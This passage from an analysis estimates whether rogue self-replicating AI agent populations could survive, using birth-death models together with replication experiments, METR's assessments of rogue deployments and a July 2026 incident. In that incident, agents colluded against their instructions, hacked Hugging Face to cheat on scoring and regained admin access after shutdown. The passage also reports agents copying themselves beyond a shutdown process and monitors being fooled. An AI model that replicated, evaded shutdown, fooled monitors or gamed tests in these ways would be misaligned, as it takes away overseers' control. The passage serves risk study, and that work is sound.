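Shared luck also moves the threshold itself. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) shows that when a whole population shares random shocks, its persistence depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors and not on their ordinary average. Applied to this example, the test is whether the logarithm of the population rises on average, which requires:

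p · ln 1.8 + (1 − p) · ln 0.8 > 0

The success rate must now exceed 27.5 percent instead of 20 percent, and a group needs about 7,800 agents to reach that rate. Between 463 and 7,800 agents, the expected population rises with each attempt but a typical population shrinks, as in the earlier case of events that removed 90 percent of a population.

The size of each step also matters, although it does not affect the critical size in the original equations. If κ is 0.1 and μ is 0.02, the break-even rate is still 20 percent, but a success adds only 8 percent to the population and a failure removes 2 percent. The threshold with chance included is then about 615, much closer to 463.

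A population could reduce the effect of this shared luck by making many separate attempts at once, but it would lose some of the benefit of cooperation. If 800 agents worked as fifty independent groups of 16, each group would succeed only 10 percent of the time. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, the population would shrink by about 10 percent per round of attempts, and having fifty groups would make this decline fairly reliable.

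## Putting numbers on a small rogue AI population

To estimate a rogue AI population's chance of survival, an analyst needs to know:

- how many agents it starts with
- how fast each agent adds others (λ)
- how fast it loses agents, and whether defenders find them one at a time, remove a fixed number a month or shut them all down at once
- how far the agents share a fate because they run the same model or depend on the same machines and accounts
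- how many separate escapes take place

Laboratory tests and one large incident in July 2026 offer some evidence on each of these. But the tests measure what agents can do in a setting that researchers have prepared, not the real-world rates that the formulas require.

### What the replication tests measured

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues released in 2025, tests the skills that replication would require separately, so an agent that does well on it might still fail to combine them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries are independent, a 7 percent chance of success per try is enough for that.

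Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence, in which each agent had to break into a prepared machine and leave behind a working copy of a model. Each machine had one simple weakness and no active defences. The table gives the success rates for the first target, with and without the runs in which the agent refused the task. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

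| Agent | Excluding refusals | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The improvement within a year is striking, but the samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 22 and 47 percent.

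The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves. This violates the birth-death model's assumption that every unit has the same rates. If Opus 4.6 founded a population this way, every later agent would be a Qwen agent, with a success rate of 19 percent instead of Opus 4.6's 81 percent. When Qwen copies attacked a second and then a third target, the rate was 9 percent and then 6 percent, although the targets also differed.

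### From success rates to growth rates

Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B and its copies spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a naive extrapolation, an agent that makes one attempt an hour, with a one in three chance of success, would add 240 agents a month on average.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed each agent on that schedule, with the same chance every day, the loss rate μ would be about 2.1 a month. The chance that a population starting from one agent dies out is μ/λ, which would then be less than 1 percent.

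That figure is unreliable because the researchers told each agent where its target was. Outside the experiment, an agent would first have to find a machine that is vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale. If an agent finds one suitable machine a month, it adds on average only a third of an agent a month, which is well below μ, so the population is certain to die out.

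The same laboratory result is therefore compatible with near-certain survival and with certain extinction, depending on how often agents find suitable targets. With the ten-day detection figure, agents that succeed a third of the time replace their losses on average if each finds a target about every five days. At an 81 percent success rate, one every 12 days is enough. At 6 percent, each agent needs more than one a day. The detection figure is a guess here, since it comes from ordinary intrusions. A hidden AI model might be easier to notice because it moves large files and keeps expensive chips busy.

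The growth rate also depends on whether agents try to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, success on the UK AI Security Institute's own replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. In other experiments, models did try to replicate, usually after researchers had set up a trigger, such as telling a model that they would replace it. Someone who deliberately releases a replicating agent removes this uncertainty by instructing it to spread.

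### When more copies do not mean more chances

Even the starting number is hard to define, because one server can run many agents and switching it off stops all of them. A hundred agents on one server therefore count as one unit in estimates of whether they would survive a shutdown of that server.

An experiment at Shanghai AI Laboratory shows the difference between adding copies and becoming harder to eliminate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 21 AI model variants to keep a service available on a computer cluster. The service was the agent itself, and an automated process kept reducing the number of running copies. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate copy of itself that the process would not reach.

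Eighteen of the 21 variants launched extra copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning mode completed it most often, in 70 percent of runs. Mistral Small 3.1 added copies in every run but never moved them out of reach, which in the model raises λ without changing the shared risk.

The successful agents were still on the same cluster, so its operator could presumably have stopped them too. The models were also instructed to keep the service available, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

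### How easily companies could stop a rogue deployment

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI, examined the loss side of the problem inside AI companies. It studied what METR calls rogue deployments, sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust.

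METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents' deployment would not have been robust, meaning that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and it would not have withstood a high-priority effort to shut it down. So the main danger to a population on a company's own machines is that all its members will be shut down together soon after discovery.

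It is less clear how soon the AIs would be discovered. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR thinks current models need written reasoning for tasks this hard.

Any company could have withdrawn from METR's assessment without METR saying so, and METR admits that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected some of its judgment calls. The assessment covered agents used within AI companies, so it gives no loss rate for agents on machines that no AI company controls. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

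### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and warned that these agents had made mistakes.

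The incident is the largest case here of agents acting together against their instructions, but it gives no value for λ because the agents did not copy themselves. The group grew by drawing in agents that OpenAI had already started, and again when OpenAI launched new batches. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six, but OpenAI's launch schedule limited how many could join.

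METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, rather than to stay running. A population trying to survive might have grown faster or been more careful. But METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Crawley and Tanaka's critical size depends on this kind of benefit.

The losses came in large blocks. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once. All eleven agents classed in the analysis as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. It may not have been a defensive measure.

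The deliberate shutdown came later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI says in its technical report that on July 20 it found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. It stopped the test, and by July 23 it had reports that all work using the main model's family had shut down. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version of the model that was still in light use.

This fits METR's earlier finding that a company could shut down a rogue deployment once it made this a priority. But the first message on the main board dates from July 8, so the agents had about 12 days before OpenAI connected them with the attack. In 12 days, a population that grows by 22 percent a month would become only 8 percent larger, while one that doubled every day would become about 4,000 times as large. So although the ratio λ/μ determines a population's odds of surviving independent losses,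 its size by the time anyone reacts depends on the absolute speed of growth.

Stopping the agents also did not remove everything they had produced. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Weeds pose a similar problem, because they can return from seed in the soil after someone has pulled up every plant.

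Two mass losses in about 15 days would suggest a rate of four a month, but with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 a month, even if the losses were random events of the same kind. They probably weren't, and both affected agents running on a company's own systems.

### Illustrative odds for 1, 10 and 100 agents

None of this evidence establishes the inputs, so the next table uses invented ones to show how a population's chance of lasting indefinitely depends on the kind of loss it faces. In every row, each agent adds 1.2 agents a month, and defenders discover each agent independently at a rate of one a month. One row includes only this danger, and the others add more. A shared shutdown, where included, removes every agent at once. It arrives at a rate of 0.1 a month during the first year and cannot happen after that.

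| Dangers | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery only | 17% | 84% | >99.9% |
| Plus hunters who remove 2 a month | 0.5% | 32% | >99.9% |
| Plus hunters who remove 20 a month | <0.001% | <0.001% | 44% |
| Plus a shared shutdown | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Plus a shared shutdown and hunters who remove 2 a month | 0.1% | 10% | 30% |

If agents are discovered independently of one another, a population of ten is fairly safe and a population of a hundred is almost certain to last. If hunters are removing agents, survival depends on whether the population starts above or below a critical size, which is 10 agents when the hunters remove two a month and 100 when they remove twenty. If a shared shutdown is possible, the chance of survival is at most 30 percent, because that is the chance that no shutdown happens during the year.

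All these figures hold only if λ exceeds μ. An analyst who gives that a 50% chance should halve every number in the table.

The shared-shutdown rows also assume that the shutdown reaches every agent. OpenAI found one more active version on July 29, which is a reason to question this. Suppose a shutdown strikes a hundred agents at the start, each has an independent chance of escaping, and those that escape then face only independent discovery. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping, the shutdown removes about 90 of them and would look like a success on the day, but the population still lasts 81 percent of the time. That falls to 15 percent if the chance of escape is 1 percent, and to just under 2 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

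### One escape of ten agents or ten escapes of one

If all agents are independent, ten separate escapes of one agent together have the same 84 percent chance of leaving at least one lasting population as a single escape of ten agents, because in both cases the agents disappear only if all ten lines die out.

At the other extreme, the ten escapes might all succeed or all fail together. For instance, defenders who can recognise one copy of the model may be able to recognise all of them. In that case, ten escapes have the same 17 percent chance as one. The true figure for ten escapes lies somewhere between 17 and 84 percent, and more precise estimates of λ and μ would not narrow that range.

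A shared shutdown makes the difference larger. The next table divides a hundred agents into different numbers of escapes, with the same rates. In the middle column, one shutdown reaches every escape. In the last column, each escape faces its own independent shutdown.

| Escapes | One shutdown reaches all | Separate shutdown for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 escape of 100 agents | 30% | 30% |
| 10 escapes of 10 agents | 30% | 95% |
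| 100 escapes of 1 agent | 30% | 99% |

The July incident was close to the middle column. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same internal model, on systems that OpenAI controlled. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. Nobody can do the same for a model whose weights are public, but its copies might still depend on the same cloud providers, payment accounts or software. Cutting off one of these could stop many agents at once.

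Escapes can also follow one another because they have a common cause. Greenblatt (2026) mentions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. OpenAI erased one board on July 6, and agents launched from July 7 onwards had begun communicating in a new way by the following afternoon. If a model tends to produce a certain behaviour, stopping one group of agents doesn't prevent the next group from repeating it.

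Repeated escapes can therefore make a lasting rogue population likely, even if each escape has a low chance of success. In the table of odds for 1, 10 and 100 agents, a lone agent that faces both independent discovery and a shared shutdown has a 5 percent chance of surviving. If escapes are independent, ten such escapes have a 40 percent chance of leaving at least one lasting population, and fifty have a 92 percent chance.

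Defenders can change this by learning from each failure. Suppose each failed escape leads to improvements that halve the next escape's chance of founding a lasting population, starting from 5 percent. The total chance of a lasting population then stays just under 10 percent, however many escapes follow. But the chance could also rise from one escape to the next if each new generation of AI models is more capable than the last. Over many escapes, the outcome depends on which side improves faster, and that can't be determined from a Lanchester model with constant rates.

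### Could anyone eradicate such a population?

METR proposed a "rogue replication threat model" in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat in this model. Researchers disagree about whether governments and companies could eliminate such agents completely.

People who doubt that a rogue AI population could be shut down point out that suitable computer chips are spread around the world and that many countries would have to cooperate. A population divided into dozens or hundreds of separate cells might survive the loss of any one of them. Governments have spent heavily on fighting insurgencies and criminal hacking networks without eliminating them. Air and colleagues warn that replicating agents would have no single off switch.

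Critics reply that a rogue population becomes easier to find as it grows, because more agents need more computing power, which costs money and leaves traces. Even if defenders can't prevent the crimes that bring in money, they might still be able to stop the agents from spending it on computers. Legitimate companies also have far more chips and can use their own AI agents in defence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Some people who think rogue agents would be hard to eradicate accept that the agents would probably control only a small share of the world's computing power. They claim that a small population could persist, without claiming that it could take over.

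In a birth-death process whose loss rate rises with population size, growth can increase detection without causing extinction. Suppose the birth rate λ stays at 1.2 per agent per month, while each agent's rate of loss rises from 1 a month in a tiny population to 1.2 in a population of 100. The population tends to grow when it is below 100 agents and shrink when it is above 100, so detection holds it at around 100. If agents are lost independently, chance losses alone would take well over a thousand years on average to wipe it out.

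If detection rises fast enough to hold the population at 20, a chance run of independent losses ends it in about four years on average. At either size, an event that shuts down every agent at once, and happens every ten months on average, would end the population within ten months on average. Slow, steady detection can keep a rogue population small, but eliminating it in a reasonable time probably requires either much stronger detection or something that reaches every agent at once.

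*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* presents the more pessimistic view. It is a fictional scenario, posted on the forum LessWrong, that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*. In it, there are about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026 and a million by early 2027, and governments can't eliminate them without shutting down most data centres. The scenario includes forecasts, but it isn't evidence. If one agent had started the population in June, it would have had to double about every nine days to reach 100,000 by November. Nobody in these tests measured that rate outside a laboratory.

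But people release most of the scenario's agents on purpose, often with money to get started. If releases continued steadily, defenders could remove every agent and still face new ones the following month. At the rates in the first row of the odds table, one release a month would produce a lasting population about every six months on average.

AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release. These rules govern what each company does with its own models and don't affect someone who downloads a public one.
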